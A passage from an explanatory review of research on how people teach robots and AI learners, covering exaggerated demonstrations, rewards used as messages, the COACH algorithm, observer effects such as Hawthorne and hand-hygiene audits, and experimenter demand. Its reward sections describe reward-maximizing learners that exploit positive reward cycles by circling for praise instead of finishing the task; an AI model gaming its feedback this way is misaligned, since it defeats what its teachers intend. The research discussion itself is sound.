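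A second robot uses the pauses to divide the recording into steps. Rohlfing and colleagues' software counted a pause whenever the hand moved slower than 25 pixels per second for more than three consecutive video frames, and the robot could apply the same rule. At each pause, it notes which cup is inside which. The tap doesn't change the arrangement, because the cup comes down where it was, and the stops in midair fall between one arrangement and the next. That leaves three changes: green into blue, yellow into green, and red into yellow. The robot can then plan its own movements to make these changes, without the taps and stops.

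This works for stacking cups because only the result matters. Nagai and Rohlfing also mention a task in which parents get salt out of a shaker by tilting or tapping it. The shaker may end up where it started, so a robot that tracks only the positions of objects would discard the tapping and detect no change. Parents tap a cup for emphasis but tap a salt shaker to get the salt out, and the robot can't distinguish the two from the movement alone.

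Vollmer and colleagues had people teach eight tasks. In four the goal mattered, as in hanging up a phone, and in the other four the manner mattered, as in showing how to wipe a window. People moved faster in the manner tasks (0.36 meters per second, against 0.21 in the goal tasks) and along rounder, much longer paths. The researchers propose that a robot could use these differences to tell the two kinds of task apart. However, the differences may come from the tasks themselves rather than from any effort to explain them, since wiping a window takes wide, round movements anyway and nobody in the experiment performed the tasks without teaching them.

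In an older method, the robot receives several demonstrations and keeps whatever varies least between them. This removes accidental wobbles, but if a parent pauses before every cup in every demonstration, the pause barely varies, so the robot will treat it as essential. Recordings of the same person doing the task when they aren't teaching would be more informative, because the actions the task requires should appear in both kinds of recording, and most of the emphasis only in the demonstrations.

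The robot can also make a deliberate mistake to see whether the teacher objects. After each demonstration, Vollmer and colleagues' robot either copied the whole path or moved the object straight to its final position. In manner tasks, where the path matters, people demonstrated the action 3.0 times on average if the robot took the straight path and about 1.5 times if it copied the path. They evidently saw that the straight path missed the point of the action.

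People demonstrated the goal tasks about 2.3 times when the robot went straight to the goal and 1.6 times when it copied their path, although the straight path should have been good enough for a task like putting a phone on the hook. (The paper describes this difference as significant in one place and not significant in another.) People may have cared about details that the researchers considered incidental, or may have taken a faithful copy as proof that the robot had been paying attention. In either case, a robot that relied on its teachers' reactions would learn to copy their style along with the task.

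### Whether exaggeration helps the learner

Infants prefer to watch motionese. Brand and Shallcross found this preference at both 6 to 8 months and 11 to 13 months, according to *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration*. The same appears to hold for sign language. Przednowek describes studies by Masataka in which deaf mothers signed more slowly and with larger movements to their infants than to adult friends. Infants, including hearing infants who had never seen sign language, looked longer at recordings of the signing directed at infants.

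Longer looking doesn't prove that infants learn more. Some studies have found that infants also learn better from exaggerated actions, but the movement may not be the only cause. In Schreiner et al. (2020), *Infant-Directed Speech Facilitates Action Learning*, how mothers spoke predicted how well infants learned an action, even after accounting for how the mothers moved. This correlation comes from natural interactions, so mothers may have spoken differently to infants who were already quick or attentive.

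Researchers can synthesize each part of an exaggerated speaking style on its own, so experiments can test the parts separately. Speech to babies has a high pitch and large swings in pitch. Przednowek reports that Trainor and Desjardins tested whether infants of 6 to 7 months could tell two vowels apart. The infants did better when the pitch glided than when it was steady, but worse when it was high than when it was low, probably because a high pitch conveys affection rather than information about vowels. Not every part of motionese necessarily helps either.

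For machines, the evidence is more indirect. Nagai and Rohlfing ran their films through a model of visual attention that has no built-in information about people or cups. It picks out whatever differs most from its surroundings in color, brightness, edges, flicker or motion. When parents held still, the model no longer picked out their hands, and the colors and edges of the cups counted for more. This effect was significant before and during the task. The model also picked out the cups more often just before the task began and just after it ended, which would help a robot compare the two states, but these differences were only statistical trends.

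During the task, the model attended to the parent's face more often when parents were demonstrating for infants than for adults. A robot can look at the face for signs that something important is about to happen, but it also has to learn that smiling is not part of the task, such as stacking cups, that it is being shown.

Nagai and Rohlfing did not train a robot on these films, and the humanoid in Vollmer and colleagues' study only replayed the path or the end point it had just recorded. The closest thing to a test of learning is the grid game, where a standard algorithm made better inferences from showing than from doing. A test for movement would train one robot on parents' demonstrations for infants and an identical robot on the same parents' demonstrations for adults. The test would have to score both the finished stack and the time taken, because a robot that copies the pauses could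 build a better stack but take longer.

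## Rewards and punishments used as messages

People can teach a learner by demonstrating a task, or by letting it act and then responding, as dog owners do with biscuits and scoldings. In standard reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Experiments with virtual dogs suggest that people usually intend their rewards as messages to the learner instead.

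### Two ways to read a biscuit

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) set out two hypotheses about what teachers expect of a learner in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested them at greater length in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. If people use feedback as reinforcement, they expect the learner to seek as much reward as it can get, so they should arrange the rewards so that the right behavior earns the most. If people use feedback as communication, they give a reward to signal that the last action was right, and they expect the learner to work out from this feedback what behavior they have in mind.

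Each hypothesis has a matching learner. A reward-maximizing learner picks the action with the highest Q(s, a), the expected total reward from the grid games, except that the rewards are now the teacher's feedback:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + γ·f₁ + γ²·f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for the action itself, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback for the steps that follow. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

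An action-signaling learner instead uses Bayes' rule to infer the teacher's policy, which is a complete rule for what to do in every state. The observers in the grid games also used Bayes' rule, but not to infer policies. The learner is built to assume that the teacher will praise actions that match that policy and punish actions that don't.

If the whole task is to press one lever, both learners end up pressing it, and the teacher's feedback doesn't show which learner the teacher had in mind. The difference appears in tasks with several steps, where a learner can return to an earlier point and earn the same praise again.

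### A loop that pays

Suppose a dog has to take two steps along a garden path and a third through the door of the house. Its owner rewards each of these steps with +1. From the spot in front of the door, the dog can also return to the start by crossing a flowerbed, which earns a scolding worth −1.

One circuit of the path and flowerbed gives the dog +1, +1 and −1, a net gain of 1 point, and returns it to where it began. Going straight indoors earns a total of 3 points, going in after one circuit earns 4, and going in after ten earns 13. Because each extra circuit adds a point, a dog that only wants rewards will never go in.

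An impatient dog may still circle. At γ = 0.9, going straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while circling forever is worth (1 + 0.9 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.9³), or about 4.02. Circling remains the better choice as long as γ is above about 0.81. Raising the reward at the door wouldn't stop a perfectly patient dog from circling, because it can collect that reward later. At γ = 0.9, the reward would have to exceed 2.6. A simpler fix is to stop rewarding the steps along the path, or to make the scolding subtract more than the 2 points that the path adds.

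An action-signaling dog doesn't have this problem. From the same numbers, it learns that the two steps along the path are right and the flowerbed is wrong, so it goes indoors.

Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. People who use feedback as an incentive should avoid creating one, or remove it once they see a learner exploit it, but people who use feedback as a comment have no reason to do either.

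### Training virtual dogs

Ho and colleagues built a three-by-three garden of tiles. A dog had to get from the bottom left tile to a house at the top right by going up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles were flowerbeds. If people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, the dog could get more reward than punishment from a six-step loop: up, up and right along the path, down twice through the flowerbeds, and left onto the starting tile.

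In the first experiment, 39 online workers watched 24 different dogs take one step each. They responded to each step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Their responses to the six steps of the loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. When asked about dogs' preferences, 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing.

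The responses fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could keep earning praise by pacing back and forth. Neither hypothesis had predicted this. These people may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the way to the house later. In the 2015 analysis of the same responses, only one person's feedback looked like a system of incentives.

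A shock seems more like an incentive and praise more like a message, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people in two groups. One group could give only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and the other only words. People created loops that gave the learner a net reward about equally often in both groups (36 of 40 with physical feedback and 35 of 40 with words).

A good trainer might still use incentives, rewarding every step at first and then weaning the dog off the rewards. To test whether people were doing this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script and improved regardless of what people did. After two days of perfect performance, it walked the six-step loop. Its total reward for the loop averaged 0.67 and was positive with 24 of the 37 people. Another 41 people saw seven perfect days before the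 loop, and the average total was then 0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero.

People do wean the learner off rewards, which fits the incentive hypothesis better than the first experiment's results did, but they do it slowly. After a week without a mistake, a correct step along the path still earned about 0.43. Slightly harsher punishments would have removed the net gain at once.

In the last set of experiments, the learners did learn from the feedback. Each of 540 people trained one of six algorithms, four reward-maximizing and two action-signaling, over ten simulated days. People taught all six to stay on the path. They also taught the action-signaling learners to enter the house, but mostly failed to teach this to the reward-maximizing learners, which walked around collecting praise. A simulated teacher that used incentives could teach the task to all six algorithms, so the reward-maximizing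 learners were capable of learning it.

The reward-maximizing algorithms that planned ahead using a map of the garden were generally harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops. People did not cut back their praise when this happened, and in one version they gave the planning algorithms slightly more. The results were similar when the learner was a muddy four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

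Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. Alternatively, people may be trying to set up incentives and doing it badly. The 2019 paper acknowledges that even people who understand reinforcement learning often mistakenly create rewards that a learner can keep collecting by repeating a loop of actions. The last experiments make a simple oversight less likely, since people watched their dogs circle for days with a bonus at stake. But they may have seen the circling without realizing that their praise caused it. Under either explanation, a designer should avoid maximizing people's praise, but only the first supports treating every piece of praise as a considered message.

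Everyone also knew that the dogs and the child were not real. Ho and colleagues did not test whether real dogs and children interpret rewards as comments. A real dog may get tired or bored before it completes many circuits.

### Sophie's kitchen

Roboticists had found the same mismatch years earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie ran a standard reward-maximizing algorithm. Players could use the mouse at any time to send her a green (positive) or red (negative) message of any size, and could click on an object to show that the message was about it.

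On average, 69.8 percent of the messages were positive. Most players already favored praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing most things wrong, so her improvement can't explain this. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that players may have wanted to encourage her, or may have given up on criticism because she didn't visibly react to it. MacQuarrie (2012) summarizes a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal that is relevant to both ideas. Praise and blame evened out when players had a separate way to encourage the robot, and the robot learned faster when it responded to criticism by undoing its last action.

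Many players also used feedback to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 praised the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of her. There was nothing about an empty bowl to reward, so the players must have meant something like "use this". But the algorithm credited the praise to whatever Sophie had just done. If she had just put down the flour she needed, the praise for the bowl taught her that putting down flour was good.

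The communication hypothesis of the dog experiments doesn't cover messages about the future, because it assumes that praise always refers to the last action. A learner that treats every message as a comment on the past would still misread such messages.

All but one of the players managed to teach Sophie the task despite the mismatch, but it affected how well she learned. Later versions designed around these habits learned more quickly and effectively, according to *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of the project from the MIT Media Lab.

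### Feedback that depends on the learner's skill

A parent may cheer when a toddler gets half the soup into their mouth and object when a ten-year-old does the same. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people also judge a virtual dog against its earlier performance. Online workers trained a dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told them their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, the alright dog took a safe detour, and the good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

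MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback on the first step of that round, which was the same step for every dog. They propose that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the average value of the learner's usual behavior from that point. An advantage is therefore positive if the action is better than what the learner normally does, and negative if it is worse. The advantages in the table are illustrative and assume that crossing the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The average feedback comes from the experiment and is on a scale from −50 to 50.

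| Dog's earlier behavior | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (crossed green tiles) | 6 − 0 = +6 | +9.8 |
| Alright (took the detour) | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Good (took the shortest safe route) | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 |

The same step earned mild praise from people with a bad dog and criticism from everyone else. Feedback therefore depends on the learner's skill, contrary to the assumption behind many earlier algorithms. But the advantage explains only part of the pattern, because people with an alright dog should have been neutral but were at least as critical as people with a good dog. They may have compared the dog with the best possible route, or lost patience after watching the same detour three times. Telling people that their dog was "bad" may also have encouraged them to grade it generously.

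### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), that treats feedback as an advantage. After each action, it changes the numbers θ that determine the learner's behavior:

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the person's feedback, α sets the size of the change, and π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. Praise makes the last action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The formula divides by π(s, a) because a common action gets feedback more often than a rare one, and could otherwise become more likely for that reason alone.

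Many reinforcement-learning systems adjust their behavior according to whether an action was better than usual, which a component called the critic estimates. COACH uses a person as the critic. For example, someone teaching a dog a route can praise a detour while the dog is still performing badly and criticize the same detour later, and both messages push the dog toward the best route. Once the dog takes the best route every time, that route is no longer better than usual (its "advantage" is zero), so the trainer can stop giving feedback without undoing the training.

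The average direction of learning also stays the same if a trainer raises or lowers the feedback for every action in a given state by the same amount. So the harsh ratings for the alright dog would do no lasting harm if the same people rated the shortest route higher and the green tiles lower by the right amounts. We can't tell from the experiment whether they would, because every dog took the same step.

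In a test on a real robot with wheels and a camera, COACH learned five behaviors, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The trainer gave rewards of +1 or +4 and punishments of −1 by pressing buttons on a game controller. Since people react with a delay, the algorithm applied each press to what the robot had done about a fifth of a second earlier.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER, an older algorithm that predicts how much feedback each action will get and picks the action with the highest prediction. They gave a robot running TAMER many rapid rewards for standing still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stood still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier burst that it lowered TAMER's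 prediction for standing still below its prediction for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely.

The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used the methods that COACH was designed for, so the test doesn't show how well COACH would work for someone new to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn directly from images in the video game Minecraft.

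In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can settle on inferior behavior when people give ordinary rewards, when they comment on whether an action fits the policy they want, and even when their feedback is an advantage. They proved that a revised version, E-COACH, converges with all three kinds of feedback. This is useful because, as the dog trainers' different patterns show, a designer can't count on everyone to use the same kind.

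### What a teacher's silence means

When a teacher gives no feedback, COACH learns nothing, and a reward-maximizing learner treats the silence as a reward of zero. But silence can be informative if the learner accounts for the teacher's habits. MacGlashan and colleagues describe SABL, an algorithm by Loftin and colleagues that treats feedback as evidence about the policy the teacher wants. SABL models how often the teacher gives explicit praise or criticism, and it can learn these rates.

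Suppose one teacher praises 80 percent of correct actions, criticizes 20 percent of wrong ones, and otherwise says nothing. This teacher is silent after 20 percent of correct actions and 80 percent of wrong ones. If the learner starts out thinking its action is equally likely to be correct or wrong, silence lowers the probability that it was correct to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20 percent. If a second teacher praises only 20 percent of correct actions and criticizes 80 percent of wrong ones, the same silence raises the probability to 80 percent.

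A teacher's habits can also change during training. The dog trainers gave smaller rewards as their dog improved, and MacGlashan and colleagues note that other studies had seen trainers give less feedback over time, though fatigue could also explain that. The first teacher might begin to praise only 20 percent of correct actions because the learner has mastered the task. If the learner still assumes the old rate of praise, it will count each silence as evidence of a mistake and may abandon what it has learned. SABL is vulnerable to this because it assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current skill.

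Feedback can also become more frequent as training goes on. In Sophie's kitchen, players gave more and more messages per action over the first three quarters of training, and told the researchers they had realized their feedback was helping. A designer therefore can't assume that silence late in training means approval.

### What people say they would do

A log of button presses doesn't show whether a teacher withheld feedback on purpose or stopped paying attention. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, avoided this problem by asking for written answers. The 34 participants watched videos of two simulated robots, one learning to clean a room without hitting the furniture and the other learning to push a box of medication across a table. They saw each robot at an early, a middle and a late stage of training, and after each video they wrote how they would help the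 robot if they could. This produced 204 free-form responses.

Hilpert and colleagues sorted the signals in these responses into five kinds: praising or criticizing the robot, correcting a specific movement, demonstrating the task, giving the robot information such as a map of the room, and deliberately holding back. They interpret holding back as a way to make the robot more independent or to test what it has learned. Their example supports this less clearly, because the person wrote about not moving objects around once the robot had started to learn the best path, and might still have praised the robot.

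The signals are part of a larger scheme called TOSS, for triggers (what prompts a teacher to step in), objectives, signals and strategies. The triggers are consistent with the idea that feedback depends on the robot's skill. Some people compared the robot's performance with how it had done earlier, and others with what the task required. An algorithm designed for only one of these comparisons will misinterpret some teachers' feedback.

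People also suggested changes that they couldn't convey with a praise button, such as giving the cleaning robot a sensor or removing some of the vases. If someone thinks the robot needs a sensor but can only press "good" or "bad", their feedback may carry little information about the action it follows.

Hilpert and colleagues used videos because they think live experiments hide how people want to teach. In their view, live teachers see that a robot isn't learning as they expected and adapt their signals to compensate for its flaws, so the signals researchers record are partly workarounds. This argument relies on a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues of how people teach robots that make errors.

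The earlier experiments only partly support this. Players in Sophie's kitchen tried clicking on objects, saw no effect and mostly stopped. But the dog trainers kept praising steps along the path even while their dogs exploited the praise. People may find it easier to drop a signal that does nothing than to notice that a signal is doing harm.

The TOSS study can't measure how much live teachers compensate, because it had no live group for comparison. Its 34 participants could not intervene, so they never saw a robot respond to them, and some might have taught quite differently if they had. They had also read an introduction to how people teach robots, which may have suggested some of the signals to them.

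### Teachers who are wrong about the learner

Feedback meant as a message can fail if the teacher is wrong about how the learner will interpret it. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) tested whether pointing out such failures improves teaching. The 150 participants taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it three tokens at a time, over up to 25 rounds. The robot learned whatever the tokens had in common, or that they all differed in some respect. In each round, participants also wrote down what they meant to teach, but the robot never saw these notes.

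Someone might want to teach the robot about large tokens but show it three small ones of different colors, so the robot learns about small tokens instead. One group of 50 would have received positive feedback for this, because the robot had learned something. A second group received feedback on whether the robot had learned what they intended, which a language model helped to judge. A third group received neither kind of feedback.

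People who got feedback on their intentions scored 80.9 percent of the maximum, compared with 73.4 percent for those told only whether the robot had learned something and 68.3 percent for those given neither kind of feedback. The difference between the first two groups is barely significant in a one-sided test and would not be significant in the more usual two-sided test.

Richter and colleagues also conclude that this feedback improved people's understanding of the robot, but participants' own ratings don't support that. When asked whether they had a correct idea of how the robot learned, the group that got feedback on their intentions gave an average rating of 2.06 out of 5, slightly lower than the other two groups (2.24 and 2.28). People in that group may have learned to avoid certain mistakes without knowing why they were mistakes.

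Teachers can also be wrong about whether the robot is learning at all. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) sorted 20 papers on robot teaching by when the robot updated what it knew and when its behavior would have made a teacher think it had. Although some of the robots learned nothing during the interaction, their gaze and scripted reactions made them look as if they were learning. People still adapted their teaching to these robots, but this could not improve what the robots did later. Similarly, all 37 people who trained the scripted dog in Ho and colleagues' experiment rated it as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback, though it ignored the feedback completely.

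## People who are watched but not asked to teach

Everyone who trained a virtual dog or taught the humanoid robot knew that they were teaching and that somebody would see what they did. If they would have changed their behavior just as much for an onlooker who learned nothing, the learner didn't cause the change. Workplaces offer a comparison, because researchers and inspectors have long watched factory workers, doctors and nurses while no AI learned from them.

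### The lighting experiments at Hawthorne

People often call the observer effect the "Hawthorne effect", after a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. From 1924 to 1927, engineers there varied the lighting for women who assembled switches and wound coils, to see whether brighter light made them faster. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lamps, because the women were responding to the attention.

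For decades nobody properly analyzed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and most scholars thought the data no longer existed. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, located them in two archives and found that they didn't show the textbook pattern. The engineers had changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output jumped from Saturday to Monday after these changes, but it jumped just as much when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturdays were always slow.

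Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect. Output was 3 to 4 percent higher while experiments were running than before they began, after allowing for the weather, the amount of light and the upward trend in output. This difference disappeared when they added controls for each month, so output didn't jump when an experiment started or stopped. The women also responded slightly more to lamplight, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight. But a typical change in lamplight changed output by less than 1 percent.

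Better evidence comes from studies that set out to measure the effect. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 of them, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve reported a statistically significant effect of some kind. In the eight studies of people who knew they were being observed or studied, this knowledge multiplied the odds of the behavior being measured by 1.21 on average. If people did something half the time, an increase of that size would raise it to about 55 percent of the time.

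Results varied widely around the average, and McCambridge and colleagues conclude that "there is no single Hawthorne effect". In one study they reviewed, pediatricians gave unnecessary antibiotics in 46 percent of viral cases when nobody was recording the consultation and in 17 percent when somebody was. In another, obstetricians estimated the weight of unborn babies no more accurately when they knew that researchers were checking. A likely reason is that doctors can choose to follow a rule they know, but wanting to estimate a weight correctly doesn't help much.

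### Hand washing with and without an auditor

Many hospitals send auditors to the wards to count how often staff clean their hands. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) tested how much the auditors' presence affects how often staff do so. For eight months, an electronic system in two units of a Canadian hospital logged every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked where the auditors went.

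The comparison covered 12 audits, according to Medical Xpress' *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014). The auditors came unannounced but wore white lab coats. The 60 staff who volunteered for the study knew about the electronic system, but neither they nor the auditors knew the research question.

| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
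| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| 1 to 5 minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| Out of the auditor's sight, at the same time | 1.48 |
| The dispensers an auditor would later see, one week earlier | 1.07 |

Dispenser use rose to 2.5 times its previous rate within minutes of an auditor's arrival. A busy hour on the ward can't explain this, since use didn't rise in the same way at dispensers around the corner. The rate also didn't change significantly inside patients' rooms, which auditors seldom entered.

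A count of dispenser uses doesn't show how often staff should have cleaned their hands. *Out of sight, out of mind*, a later study of two transplant wards by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, also recorded when staff had an opportunity to clean their hands. They did so about 40 percent of the time when no auditor was there and about 80 percent when one was, Vaisman says in UHN Research's *Keeping an Eye on Hand Hygiene*. The effect was strongest in the room nearest the auditor and weaker farther away, and it lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left.

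Staff change their behavior only once they notice the auditor. In *Electronic hand hygiene monitoring*, Gould, Lindström and colleagues (2020) report that the hand hygiene rate an observer recorded rose from 24 to 76 percent over five sessions as staff realized they were being watched, while the sensors showed no change in the minutes before each visit. Staff also warn each other. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection-control worker describes a nurse leaving the nurses' station to tell colleagues on their rounds that the observers had arrived and that they should wash their hands.

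Srigley's volunteers knew the sensors were recording them, yet they cleaned their hands far more often when a person was in sight. They may have cared less about a machine's record than about a colleague's opinion, or they may have stopped thinking about the sensors after a few weeks. People can get used to human observers as well. In a study that McCambridge and colleagues review, patients reported 13 percent better care when a researcher sat in on consultations, but the quality returned to its earlier level after 10 to 15 patients. Automatic logging may therefore distort people's behavior less than a visible engineer with a camera, especially if the logging runs for months.

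A system that learned about the transplant wards only from audited hours would overestimate how often staff clean their hands, putting it at four opportunities in five when the usual figure is two in five. Audited hours are a better guide than ordinary hours to how a hospital robot ought to behave, but they are a bad basis for predicting how much infection to expect on the ward.

### Guessing what the researchers want

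A nurse doesn't have to wonder what a hand-hygiene auditor wants to see. People in an experiment often have to guess, and their guesses can produce a demand effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, describe a person who chooses how much of something to do (an amount a) so as to maximize

v(a) + a · φ · E[h]

Here v(a) is what the person gets out of the choice itself. h is +1 if the researcher hopes for a high amount and −1 if they hope for a low one. E[h] is the person's estimate of h, between −1 and +1, and φ is how much the person wants to please the researcher. A person who doesn't care about pleasing the researcher (φ = 0) or has no idea what the researcher wants (E[h] = 0) behaves naturally.

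Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because the two groups read different instructions and may guess differently:

measured difference = true difference + demand effect in group 1 − demand effect in group 0

De Quidt and colleagues give the example of a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of $10 to give to another. Suppose everyone would naturally give $4. People who read that the recipient knows about the choice guess that the researcher wants generosity, and give $5. People who read that the recipient doesn't know guess the opposite and give nothing. The researcher then reports that the recipient's awareness raises giving by $5, when it actually makes no difference.

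Their remedy is to add a much plainer hint on purpose. Some participants read that the researchers expect them to do more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expect them to do less. If the added hint is stronger than any the instructions give by accident, people's natural behavior must lie between the averages of these two groups.

De Quidt and colleagues gave about 19,000 people online hints about how to act in 11 standard tasks. For a weak hint, they told people that the researchers expected them to do more, or less. For a strong one, they told people "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less. They measured the gap between the "more" and "less" groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices ordinarily vary. The gap averaged 0.13 with weak hints, ranging from almost zero to 0.29 across tasks, and 0.6 with strong hints.

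The method assumes that people go along with a hint instead of defying it. To check this, de Quidt and colleagues had people make the same choice twice, with a strong hint the second time. About 65 percent moved in the direction the researchers asked for, 30 percent didn't change, and 5 percent did the opposite.

The lowest plausible difference between two groups is the first group's average when asked for less, minus the second group's average when asked for more. The highest is the first group's average when asked for more, minus the second group's when asked for less. In one task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, either for no extra money or for a cent per 100 points. The effect of the payment was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with weak hints and between 0.23 and 1.21 with strong ones. Both ranges exclude zero, so people did work harder when paid extra.

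The same arithmetic applies to a study of AI training. Suppose people who know that a household robot is learning from them wash their hands 0.5 standard deviations longer than people who don't. If weak hints would open a gap of 0.13 in each group, guesswork could have raised the first group's average and lowered the second's by up to 0.13 each. That leaves a difference of at least 0.5 − 0.26 = 0.24.

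If we use the largest gap that weak hints produced, 0.29, guesswork could account for as much as 0.58, which is more than the whole effect. A reader therefore can't use the average from other tasks to rule out guesswork in a study of AI training. The researchers would have to add the "more" and "less" groups to their own experiment.

The right strength for the hint depends on what participants already know. They learn less about what the researcher wants from "A robot will learn from you" than from "we expect you to wash for longer", so the weak version is probably enough here. It would be too weak for annotators whose client checks their work against written guidelines. De Quidt and colleagues also note that when the experimenter stands in for a real authority such as an employer, participants' response to that authority's wishes may be part of what the researcher is trying to measure.

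The bound covers only the effect of people's guesses about the researchers' aims. Someone who washes longer to avoid looking dirty on film would do so whatever they thought the study was about.

### Pictures of eyes

An auditor in a lab coat can double the rate of hand washing, and a picture of someone watching may have some effect too. In a 2006 study, Bateson and colleagues hung pictures of either eyes or flowers above the honesty box in a university tea room, and people paid more for their drinks when the picture showed eyes. One explanation is that people evolved a reflex to protect their reputation at any sign of an observer, even a picture.

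Larger collections of data don't support this for generosity. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies) by Northover and colleagues. One combined 26 experiments with 2,700 people and found that eyes and similar cues had practically no effect on how much people gave. The other combined 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 people and found no effect on whether they gave at all. Northover says in *Can images of watching eyes increase generosity?* that the results are not the final word but that "skepticism is warranted".

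In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) published their analysis plan in advance and had people play a dictator game. Participants gave no more when eyes were on display, or even when their decisions were made public, although they felt more observed.

In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) defends the tea-room result, which he helped to produce. He argues that more laboratory games are the wrong test because people in a laboratory know they are in an experiment, whereas someone buying coffee does not. This is a fair objection, since a picture can add little for people who already assume that researchers are studying them. But *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect* reports a field test that also found no effect. Researchers dropped 540 letters in Dutch neighborhoods, and strangers were no more likely to return the ones with eyes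 on the envelope.

Pictures of eyes may discourage bad behavior more than they encourage generosity, perhaps because people can get into trouble for littering or stealing a bicycle but usually not for keeping their money in a dictator game. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* combined 15 experiments with 2,035 people and found that the pictures reduced antisocial behavior by 35 percent.

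These results matter for studies of AI training because some of those studies, including bargaining experiments with the ultimatum game, put a webcam icon on the screen. The closest evidence is *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations*, which found no effect on how much online workers gave to charity. An icon alone is therefore unlikely to make people much more generous, but it could still matter if participants think it means a camera is running. Real cameras seem to affect a minority of people. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, a review of earlier studies, estimates that about 15 percent of participants change their behavior.

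### Telling an audience from a learner

When people are watched, they mostly shift toward behavior they already know others approve of, if that behavior is easy. This could explain why a cook washes for a full minute on camera. It doesn't explain the loops in the colored-tile game well, since nobody thinks better of a player for circling over orange tiles. It explains the risky jumps even less well, because they made sense only as a message to a partner.

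Fairness and politeness are harder cases because people may behave more fairly in front of an AI either to teach it fairness or to look fair, and the behavior is the same. Researchers can separate the two motives by adding a group that is watched but not learned from. They can also measure how long the behavior lasts. On the transplant wards, hand washing returned to normal soon after the auditor left, so people who keep up their new behavior long after recording stops are probably not doing it for the observer.

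## Players who give up money to make an AI fair

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30 percent of the total, giving up money to stop the proposer from profiting from an unfair split.

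*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether responders become stricter when they know an AI is learning from their answers.

### Stricter responders

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person played 24 rounds as the responder, with offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another participant. One group of 110 read that their answers would train an AI they would encounter in a later session. A control group of 103 read nothing about training.

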